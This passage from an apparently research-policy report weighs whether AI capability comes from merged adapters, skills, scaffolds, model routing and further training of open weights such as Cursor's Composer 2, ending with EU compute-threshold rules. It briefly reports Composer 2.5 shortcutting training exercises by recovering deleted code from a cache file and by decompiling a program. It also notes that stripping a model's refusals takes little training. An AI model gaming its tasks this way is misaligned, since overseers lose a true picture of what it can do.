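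Training the parts for combination from the start may also help. FlexOlmo's modules, for example, depended on it. Liu and colleagues found that adapters they had trained themselves, with one recipe and on related tasks, did improve each other. But when they left out the 20 most relevant adapters for each task, the benefit fell almost to the level of random numbers, even though the remaining adapters came from the same recipe. A common recipe therefore wasn't enough, and the benefit had come from having an adapter for a very similar task. A public library would need either to cover an enormous range of tasks or to have a much better way of finding the rare adapter that matches.

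### Combinations that worked

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models. Three separate groups had fine-tuned these models from Mistral 7B. A program tried many merging recipes, kept the ones that scored best on a set of Japanese mathematics problems, varied them and repeated. On 250 other problems, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the merged model scored 52.0%.

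The gain is much larger than anything in the two studies of public modules, and the parent models' makers hadn't planned for it. Some of it depends on the scoring rule, which counted an answer only if it was correct and the working was in Japanese. A mathematics model that solved a problem in English got no credit. The merged model therefore only had to do its parents' mathematics in another language, not improve on it, though none of the parents could reliably do both. Sakana's researchers also chose parents with clearly complementary strengths and had over a thousand problems to guide the search. Somebody merging a dozen arbitrary downloads has neither advantage.

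In a more everyday example, someone using an image generator can combine a watercolour adapter with one trained on photographs of a particular dog and get a watercolour of that dog, which neither adapter could produce alone. This combination is easier than most because subject and style are fairly separate, and because the user can see at once whether it worked and adjust by hand how strongly each adapter applies.

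Even image adapters soon interfere with each other when combined. Shah and colleagues at Google developed ZipLoRA (2023) because simply adding a subject adapter to a style adapter often spoiled the subject or the style. Their method learns weights that reduce the overlap between the two adapters. Zhong and colleagues, in *Multi-LoRA Composition for Image Generation* (2024), found that merged adapters lost more detail as their number grew, and suggested switching between adapters while the generator refines the picture instead of merging them. Stacked image adapters are good evidence that modules made by people who didn't work together can be worth combining, at least a few at a time.

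### Laboratories that merge their own models

Both studies of public modules used language models with at most eight billion parameters, about 1/350 the size of Kimi K3. Larger models may merge better. Prateek Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialised versions of Google's PaLM 2, at sizes up to 64 billion parameters. Larger models were easier to merge, and merges of eight large specialists often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks. But the researchers had trained the specialists themselves, so the result doesn't show how well large models trained by unrelated people would merge.

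Large developers already merge their own models. Meta averaged versions trained with different data and settings when it made Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. The Canadian company Cohere had separate teams train specialist models in subjects such as code and mathematics, then merged them to make its 111-billion-parameter Command A. Hitit and colleagues note that such merges keep much of each specialist's performance in its own field but don't exceed it. ByteDance researchers averaged successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments in one pre-training run, and reported clear improvements in models the largest of which had more than 100 billion parameters (*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, 2025). In March 2026, Song and Zheng of Tencent called merging a mainstream part of developing language models.

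This shows that merging can do more than help hobbyists raise their leaderboard scores. It also supports part of the open-source argument, since Cohere's teams could work in parallel and combine the results much as programmers combine branches of a project. But all the teams worked for one company, which chose the base model, coordinated the training and could test every specialist model before merging it. Such a company knows the full lineage of its merged model. It can also retrain a specialist that interferes with the others, which someone merging downloads from a model hub usually can't do.

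For now, the laboratories' merges are better evidence that large developers have adopted merging than that capability is moving to a community. There would be evidence for community assembly if a large developer regularly merged outsiders' modules into its releases because it couldn't easily reproduce them. The adapter experiment suggests why this might be rare, since anyone with suitable examples can usually train a replacement. The main exception would be modules trained on private data.

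## Whether tools, skills and multi-model systems add capability that lasts

Tools, skills and scaffolds can raise a model's test scores by 20 points or more without changing its parameters, far more than merges of arbitrary public models have achieved. These gains support the view that capability will come from assembled modules, but only if the next base model doesn't make the tools, skills and scaffolds redundant.

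Tom Davidson and colleagues asked in 2023 how much a finished model could improve without expensive retraining. They expressed each improvement as the increase in pre-training compute that would have had the same effect. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques were equivalent to using 10 to 100 times more compute, and a scaffold called LATS was equivalent to using about 10 times more. Scaffolds have since become much more complex. Researchers now usually run the same model with and without an addition and report the difference in points or dollars.

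### What skills add to a fixed model

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what skills add on 87 tasks in eight fields. Most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each comes with a written instruction, the necessary data and an automatic test of the result. An agent attempted each task three times without skills and three times with a folder of relevant skills, which the instruction did not mention. Contributors had to write skills for a whole class of problems, and automatic checks rejected any that contained file names, numbers or commands specific to one task.

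Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. On one task, detecting intrusions into a computer network, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, sometimes because the skill prescribed an elaborate procedure when the agent's usual approach worked better.

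The average gain of 16.6 points overstates what a typical skill does for a typical task, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and reviewers had vetted the skills. The researchers also didn't give agents irrelevant text of the same length for comparison, so they can't rule out that some of the benefit came from having more text.

Skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues suggest that pre-training already covers software and mathematics well. If so, developers could make many scientific skills redundant by training on more scientific work, in line with the absorption argument.

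However, the models could not supply this know-how themselves. In three combinations, agents that wrote their own skills before attempting each task scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below agents with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written, and some skills contained errors stated with confidence.

Skills also narrowed the gap between open-weight and closed models. In the open-source scaffold OpenHands, the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% without skills and 58.4% with them, which is higher than the 51.5% OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored without skills. GPT-5.5 rose to 67.3% with skills, but its lead over GLM fell from 18.8 points to 8.9, and its lead over the open-weight Kimi K2.6 fell from 18.1 points to 13.3. Part of the reason is that weaker models have more failures left to fix. Skills eliminated 33% of GPT-5.5's failures, 38% of GLM's and 31% of Kimi's. This is encouraging for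 the assembly view because a shared module can help a weaker model more than the leader, but GPT-5.5 still scored highest when all three models had skills.

### Changing the scaffold or changing the model

Three of the models in *SkillsBench* ran both in OpenHands and in a scaffold made by the model's own developer. Without skills, the choice of scaffold changed their scores by 0.9 to 4.7 points. With skills, it changed them by 0.8 to 8.1 points, because some scaffolds make better use of skills than others.

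Other comparisons range from no detectable difference to very large ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. However, METR's agents worked alone, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

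Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most eight points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Starace's comparison of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistants, with differences of up to 28 points. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, compiled 64 cases in which the same model ran in two scaffolds and found a median difference of 15.6 points.

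To compare models fairly, a tester has to keep the scaffold fixed. DeepSWE does this with 113 software tasks written from scratch. According to Epoch AI, all current DeepSWE results come from one small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. When DeepSWE launched, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of tasks and led the next model by 16 points, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports. By autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网, the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were only five points behind the leader.

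| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenHands, no skills | *SkillsBench*, 15 models | 35.5 from best to worst; 11 for an average pair |
| Model | mini-SWE-agent | DeepSWE, autumn 2026 | 5 from the leader to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 |
| Skills | Model and scaffold | *SkillsBench* | 4.1–25.7 |
| Scaffold | Model, no skills | *SkillsBench*, 3 models | 0.9–4.7 |
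| Scaffold | Model, with skills | *SkillsBench*, 3 models | 0.8–8.1 |
| Scaffold | Model | Vats and Golev | 0–8 |
| Scaffold | Model | SWE-bench Verified, via Epoch AI | Up to 11 (GPT-5) or 15 (Kimi K2 Thinking) |
| Scaffold | Model | GAIA, via *Mingbird* | Up to 28 |
| Scaffold | Model | Donahue's 64 pairs | Median 15.6, maximum 48 |

On the tasks in *SkillsBench*, adding good skills made more difference than switching models, unless the two models were far apart. Switching between competent scaffolds usually made less difference. The high figures for GAIA and in Donahue's collection show how badly a model can do in an unsuitable scaffold, not how much an excellent one can add. Near the frontier, where several models score within a few points of each other, even a modest scaffold effect can change their order. *Mingbird* cites a study of 66 configurations in which this happened.

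Scaffolds have a much larger effect on cost. Vats and Golev found that the number of tokens a model used per solved task varied by up to 40 times depending on the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. In the strongest cases, replacing a general scaffold with one designed for the test gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that AI progress makes a given level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so the savings in those cases were equivalent to about two years of progress.

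Gundlach and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for price and the choice of test, scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. This is weaker evidence for assembly than it seems. Better models usually cost more, so adjusting for price removes part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also ran on only one test, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have fitted the scaffolds too closely to that test.

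### Gains that come from something else

A scaffold can raise a score simply by repairing a bad starting point. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes an automatic search for better settings around a small model specialised in the biology of ageing. The search appeared to fix the model's poor performance. Later checks showed that the software had been sending the model the correct answers, and that the starting configuration had failed to read any of the model's answers in a corrected test of 556 questions. Turning off the model's reasoning mode, which the search had never tried, worked about as well as the settings it found and used less than half the tokens.

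Overfitting, which inflated the scores of merged models, also affects scaffolds. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined programs that repeatedly rewrite a scaffold and keep the versions with higher scores. On average, 54% of the gain came from overfitting and 14% from using more computation per question. In one set of 35 multiple-choice questions, 21 had the same correct option, a statement that another option was right but a stronger result could be proved. A scaffold could raise its score by learning to choose that statement. Selecting scaffolds by their results on separate questions helped in 10 of 16 settings and hurt in the other 6.

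Some parts of a scaffold do help. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed components one at a time from a scaffold for a model with four billion parameters. On tasks held back from development, removing a file of accumulated lessons lowered the score by 12 points, and removing three purpose-built tools lowered it by 9. Removing the rewritten rules for the agent's behaviour made no measurable difference. The parts that helped gave the model information or new actions, which fits the large gains from skills.

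### Does the next model make a skill redundant?

Li and colleagues ran the same skills in the same scaffold on two successive versions of Claude Opus and two of MiniMax, a model from a Chinese company. Their figures therefore allow a direct test of whether newer models absorb what the skills add.

| Model in OpenHands | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Share of failures eliminated |
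|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 15.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 | 33.2% |

Without skills, Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%, which closed about a third of the gap between Opus 4.7's scores with and without skills. Adding skills still raised Opus 4.8's score by 8.4 points. If it had fully absorbed what the skills gave Opus 4.7, it would have scored at least 53.1% by itself, and the skills would have added almost nothing. The gain from skills was 2.7 points smaller than for Opus 4.7, as the absorption argument predicts, but with three attempts per task that change could easily be luck.

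MiniMax improved much more between versions, by 11.6 points without skills, or about two thirds of what the older version had gained from skills. But the newer version gained even more from skills than the older one had. A better model needs less help, but it is also better at following instructions and running the supplied code, so it can gain either more or less from a skill than a weaker model does. Difficulty using the skills may also explain why the weakest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least from them, at 4.1 points.

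These results contradict a simple version of absorption in which each release makes existing skills useless. They do not show that skills will last for years, because each comparison covers only one step between versions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

Scaffolds provide more support for absorption. SWE-agent was an early scaffold for programming. Its developers later built mini-SWE-agent to see whether a scaffold a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. Its core is about 100 lines of code. With a recent model, it solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, so the model can now do much of what programmers once wrote into the scaffold.

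Small models show a similar pattern. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. With the smallest model, the Mingbird scaffold scored 66.4% and another, pi, scored 17.2%. With the largest, they scored 96.8% and 89.3%, so Mingbird's lead shrank from 49 points to less than 8. Part of that drop is a ceiling effect, since Mingbird had almost no room left to improve. The spread across all five scaffolds did not shrink, and according to the paper, the conclusion depends on which scaffolds one compares.

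*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) suggests that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve. For example, a system called Pharos dropped several components used in an earlier one, Danus. The parts of a scaffold that divide up roles or limit how much text each agent handles may last, because they don't obviously depend on the model being weak, and any task longer than a model's context window needs some scaffold. Stronger models also make more ambitious scaffolds possible. On this account, scaffolds will remain but contain less of the know-how, which is close to what proponents of large training runs expect.

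### Several models against one

Multi-model systems are the most direct test of the claim that general ability will come from many cooperating parts. Routers, and orchestrators that divide a task among several models or agents, can use more computation than a single model, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, compared groups of agents with single agents in several popular applications and found that the groups' advantage shrank as models improved. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had become better at handling long texts and using tools, which removed many of the original reasons for dividing work among several agents.

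Multi-agent systems can lose their advantage when a single agent gets the same number of tokens for reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested this with five ways of organising agents, including debates and parallel subtasks, and with models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. On questions that require combining several facts, the single agent did as well or better, except when it could no longer make good use of a long or damaged context.

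Both findings are evidence against the idea that a general system will emerge just from having many agents. They are weaker evidence against the patchwork hypothesis, in which agents also have different tools, data and permissions.

*GLM-5.3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol en DeepSWE* (Blanco, 2026) reports a routing experiment by the cloud company Together AI, which ran GLM-5.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol four times each on DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The combined system tried the cheaper, open-weight GLM-5.3 first and called GPT-5.6 Sol only if GLM's solution failed the tests.

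| System | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, one attempt | 69.0% | $3.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt | 72.7% | $8.37 |
| GLM-5.3, then GPT-5.6 Sol after a failure | 85.9% | $6.61 |
| GLM-5.3, up to four attempts | 87.6% | About $6.20 to $7.00 (calculated) |

The combination's solve rate was 13 points higher than Sol's alone, and it cost 21% less. But it had two attempts at every task and a signal when the first had failed. Its cost is what one would expect if GLM tried every task and Sol tried only the 31% that GLM failed: $3.99 + 0.31 × $8.37 = $6.58.

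A fair comparison also lets GLM retry. With four attempts, it solved 87.6% of tasks. If it stops as soon as a solution passes, it needs a second attempt on 31% of tasks, and a third and fourth on somewhere between 12% and 25%. That averages 1.56 to 1.74 attempts per task, or $6.22 to $6.96 if every attempt costs the same. GLM alone therefore did about as well as the combination for about the same money.

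So the improvement over a single attempt by Sol came from retrying with a reliable test, and adding a second model contributed little or nothing. Developers whose software already has good tests could do the same, but most work has no automatic test that detects every failure. The result also favours downstream developers because a cheap open-weight model in a simple loop of attempts and tests beat a single attempt by a stronger closed model.

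Mixing models might help in other arrangements. SWE-agent's developers announced that randomly switching between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance. This would support the claim about systems only if the mixture beat the better of the two models running alone with the same budget and number of attempts.

### Who writes the parts

Outsiders write the great majority of skills. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in spring 2026. A January count found about 37,000, but it may have covered fewer sources. The busiest day was 7 April, when 33,692 new skills appeared.

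| Where the researchers found the skills | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplaces | 1,773,213 | 88.0% |
| GitHub and other direct sources | 234,896 | 11.7% |
| Partner inventories | 5,891 | 0.3% |

These categories don't separate skills written by model developers from skills written by other people, but developers almost certainly wrote only a small fraction of the two million. The researchers removed duplicates within each category but not between categories, so a skill that is both on GitHub and in a marketplace counts twice. They could download only 767,430 of the packages. Many of the others had been deleted or made private, or had no public source. The typical skill has only about 1,200 tokens of instructions.

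Counts of tools are less detailed. The Model Context Protocol project did not say who had built the 10,000 active servers it counted in December 2025. 凤凰网 reports that agents, tools and related infrastructure made up about 20% of the classifiable new applications hosted on Hugging Face between January and September 2026, up from 3% in 2024. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about 3,000 new applications there in April and 6,500 in September.

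As with models on a hub, the number of skills is a poor measure of their use or quality. *SkillsBench* puts the right skills in the agent's folder, but someone with a new task has to find them among two million, some of them faulty or malicious. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists a test in which a system has to choose from about 80,000 candidate skills. More skills per task aren't always better. In *SkillsBench*, scores rose by 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more, although tasks that need many skills may be harder.

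Still, the skills in *SkillsBench* came from public collections or the contributors' own professional experience, so outsiders produced the average gain of 16.6 points. This is much stronger evidence for community assembly than the experiments with recycled adapters, but it is limited, since GPT-5.5 scored 67.3 points with skills and 51.5 without them.

Model developers have an advantage in building scaffolds because they can train the model and the scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this will concentrate the industry further. Tunguz (2026), an investor, quotes a relevant comparison that the security company Endor Labs made using Cursor, an independent coding product.

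| Model and test | Developer's scaffold | Outside scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, *SkillsBench* with skills | 66.5% (Codex) | 67.3% (OpenHands) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, *SkillsBench* with skills | 61.2% (Claude Code) | 53.1% (OpenHands) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, *SkillsBench* with skills | 60.8% (Gemini CLI) | 52.8% (OpenHands) |
| GPT-5.5, Endor Labs | 61.5% (Codex) | 87.2% (Cursor) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Endor Labs | 87.2% (Claude Code) | 91.1% (Cursor) |

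*SkillsBench* found an advantage of about eight points for Anthropic's and Google's scaffolds and none for OpenAI's. Cursor did better than both developers' scaffolds in the Endor Labs test. Training a model and its scaffold together may help, but outsiders have matched or beaten the result.

Gundlach and colleagues also think scaffolds may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would strengthen the largest developers, though they say their data can't show this. Evidence from other studies mostly suggests the opposite. Epoch AI found larger scaffold effects on weaker models, and skills added more points to GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 than to GPT-5.5. If that pattern holds for newer models, assembly will most help developers who build on models somewhat behind the frontier.

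## Companies that build their models on another developer's open weights

A company with enough money can continue training all of an open-weight model's parameters with its own data and tools, rather than just attaching an adapter or writing a skill. It can use as much computation as the original developer did, or more. This saves the cost of pre-training a model from scratch and still lets the company train the model and its scaffold together.

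### American models on Chinese bases

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report found that most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters released by American organisations in the first seven months of the year were based on Chinese models. According to 华尔街见闻, the Americans had changed the originals by fine-tuning them, quantizing them, converting their format or adapting them to particular hardware. Of these changes, only fine-tuning is meant to alter what a model can do, and there is no breakdown of how many releases involved it.

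The missing breakdown matters because so few large American models were original. The main ones were Inkling from Thinking Machines, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large. A few dozen converted files, such as AMD's, would outnumber them. Perplexity, an American search company, did more substantial work in 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions that the original avoided. Conversions and retrained models would count equally in a total of American releases built on Chinese models.

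The finding is therefore better evidence of where American developers get large base models than of how much they add to them. They had few large American open models to choose from. In five of the seven months, the largest original American open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one had at least 754 billion in every month. Chinese licences were also more permissive. Among models above 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese ones and 29% of the American ones used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which allow modification and commercial use.

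The count also misses any company that keeps its retrained model private, as Cursor did.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor makes a coding product that lets users choose between models. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for models while competing with their coding products. In March 2026, Cursor released its own model, Composer 2.

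The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, identifies the base model as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor chose it for its running costs and its results on internal tests, including how well it predicted the company's own code.

Cursor trained the model in two main stages. It first continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in software that copied real Cursor sessions as closely as possible and offered the same tools. This second stage updated every parameter, not just an adapter. The system that ran and tested the model's attempts could manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in each cluster, and the training job used graphics chips in three regions of the world.

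Cursor also trained the model to summarise its own work when it neared the limit of its context window. If the agent went on to complete the task, training rewarded the summaries along with the other steps. Programmers would otherwise write this sort of function into a scaffold.

### How much of the computation was Cursor's

According to VentureBeat, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the total compute behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports that the quarter refers to pre-training compute only. That seems unlikely, because Cursor would then have had to continue pre-training for about three times as long as Moonshot's original run. Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and three times that is over 46 trillion.

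For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. It counts the training of both Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 as part of the base. Pre-training Kimi K2 alone took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives a minimum for the rest:

| | Cursor's share | Total compute, at least | Cursor's part, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | About 75% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
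| Composer 2.5 | 85% | 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

If these figures are right, both models exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although Kimi K2's pre-training run was well below it. The calculation assumes Cursor measured compute in arithmetic operations. If it counted hours of chip time instead, the totals could be lower, because reinforcement learning often uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Cursor also had a reason to stress its own contribution, since investors had valued it at $29.3 billion partly as an AI research company.

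Synopticon Research estimates that the extra training for Composer 2 cost $26 million to $35 million, on top of about $8.8 million for its base model, Kimi K2.5. The estimate is rough because it multiplies the base model's estimated cost by three or four, depending on how one reads a remark by Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger about a fourfold "scale-up", and leaves out salaries and failed experiments. The order of magnitude is probably right, though, and it is far beyond a hobbyist's budget but far below the cost of the largest training runs.

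### What the extra training added

A given share of the compute does not necessarily produce the same share of the capability. The technical report compares Composer 2 with its base model on three programming tests. Cursor built one of them, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions, and the other two are public.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
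| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figures | – | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer scores 25.3 points higher than its base model, Kimi K2.5, on CursorBench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's test of Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 using Moonshot's. Kimi K2.5 had not trained in Cursor's scaffold and may have done worse there for that reason, so part of the 8.6-point gain probably comes from fitting the model to the scaffold. CursorBench favours Composer in the same way, but it is still a useful test for Cursor's customers, who give shorter instructions than the public tests do and ask for larger changes. A typical CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests.

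Composer 2.5 gives a cleaner comparison because Cursor built it on the same version of Kimi K2.5 as Composer 2, so any improvement over Composer 2 must have come from Cursor's work. By Cursor's figures, the score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on a harder edition of CursorBench. Even against Moonshot's own figures for the base, Composer 2.5 scores 6.8 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 18.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

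Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. Cursor checked this by giving Composer 2 several attempts at each problem and counting the best one. That score rose during training along with the average score, so the model was apparently solving problems it could not solve before.

In programming, the extra training brought a model built on open weights close to the frontier of the time. Composer 2.5 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.7 on all three tests, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Composer by 13 points on Terminal-Bench. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports an average cost of $0.44 per task for a fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its highest setting in Claude Code. These results don't show that Cursor improved the model at anything besides programming.

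Cursor also uses its customers' interactions as a training signal and has released updated versions of Composer several times a day. A downstream developer with a popular product can therefore learn from its users in the way that Lambert had suggested might help closed laboratories pull ahead.

Training on this scale can also create new problems. In some of Composer 2.5's training exercises, Cursor removed a feature from a program and the model had to rewrite it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file instead. In another exercise, it decompiled a program to work out how a missing piece behaved. If these behaviors first appeared in Cursor's training, Moonshot could not have found them by testing Kimi K2.5.

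### What Cursor disclosed, and when

Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run" but does not name the model Cursor started from. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn had inspected the product's network traffic on their own computer and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Robinson then confirmed the base model, and Sanger said that leaving it out of the post had been a mistake.

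On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Cursor's technical report, which names Kimi K2.5, cites a web page accessed on 24 March, so Cursor finished the report after the discovery. Cursor named the base model when it announced Composer 2.5 in May.

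Outsiders learned about the base because of a slip by Cursor. The company had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. A more careful company could have kept its base secret for much longer.

### Other companies and fine-tuning services

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also built its model SWE-1.5 on an open model. It announced in October 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train a strong open-source base model, which it did not name. Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Fortune (2026) that "a lot of companies" were fine-tuning open models on specialised data to make models for their own industries, though he gave no number.

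Companies that can't build a training system like Cursor's can rent one. Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, supply the data and write the training procedure, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own computers. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which lets many customers share the same machines. Interconnects AI puts the service's revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

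This is a large market, but revenue is a poor guide to how many developers are in it. A service that earns $200 million a year could have 100 customers who spend $2 million each, or 20,000 who spend $10,000 each. A regulator could find the 100 fairly easily, but 20,000 would be hard to supervise one by one. Thinking Machines would at least have billing records for them, whereas nobody has a list of the people who download the weights and train on their own machines.

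### Are the developers who matter few or many?

If the downstream work that matters costs tens of millions of dollars, regulators can probably find the companies that do it, because such companies rent large numbers of chips, employ specialists and sell products under their own names. If the same work costs a few hundred dollars, thousands of people can do it, and regulators will never learn about many of them.

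The evidence suggests that only a few companies can raise a model's general programming ability to near the frontier. Cursor's own training of Composer 2 took at least 700,000 times as much compute as training an adapter for Kimi K2 on 100 million tokens. Cursor also needed a scaffold, realistic tasks and a stream of user data, which are harder to obtain than chips. The experiments with recycled adapters and merged public models found no gains comparable to Composer 2's improvement over its already strong base model.

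But this conclusion rests mainly on one company, and outsiders tend to examine the models of large companies with popular products. Someone who achieved as much in a narrower field for $50,000 might go unnoticed. Costs are also likely to fall. If the price of such training halves each year, a project that costs $30 million today will cost less than $4 million in three years.

However, making a model more dangerous without making it more capable can take little training. One such change is removing the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which had been done to one of the public fine-tuned models in the study by Hitit and colleagues. A rule that covered only companies with Cursor's budget would miss most of these modifications.

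Cursor itself soon moved from building on open weights to training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. In July, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first result of their joint training. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August (Cursor, 2026), and by the end of November the product had been renamed Grok Build, though it kept its scaffold (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). For Cursor, building on open weights was a cheap way to become good enough at training to join a large developer. That fits the view that capability will stay concentrated, although few other companies will have the same opportunity.

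### What undisclosed bases hide

Finding the company is easier than finding out what its model is built from. Cursor's release of Composer 2 was public, but anyone who thought it was an entirely new model would not have known to look up existing tests of Kimi K2.5, the Moonshot model it was built on. An estimate of Composer 2's training compute that left out Moonshot's share would also have been too low.

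A model's base matters most when someone discovers a fault in it. If researchers found a hidden weakness in Kimi K2.5 that survives further training, Moonshot could warn the partners it knows about, and Hugging Face could list the published derivatives that name their parent model. Neither could list every private product built on the downloaded weights. Moonshot has a growing commercial reason to keep track, because Kimi K3's licence, according to Interconnects AI, entitles it to a share of some users' revenue, but companies that want to avoid paying have an equally good reason to conceal their base.

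## Compute thresholds when capability is added after the first training run

Cursor used about three times as much compute to train Composer 2 from its base model, Kimi K2.5, as had gone into training the base model itself. A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute must specify whether to add the two amounts together, and whether the duties fall on the company that trained the base model or the company that trained it further. The European Union's rules address these questions in the most detail. California, and later New York, set a compute threshold ten times the EU's.

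### What the European rules count

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and its provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act sets no numerical threshold for generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a description. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data typically takes about that much compute.

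Heavier duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP, where the law presumes that a model is among the most capable in existence and therefore poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. All of these duties also apply to open-source models.

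Compute isn't the only test. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The total is cumulative, and the guidelines set out what goes into it:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters | Evaluations and safety tests |
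| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training of models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
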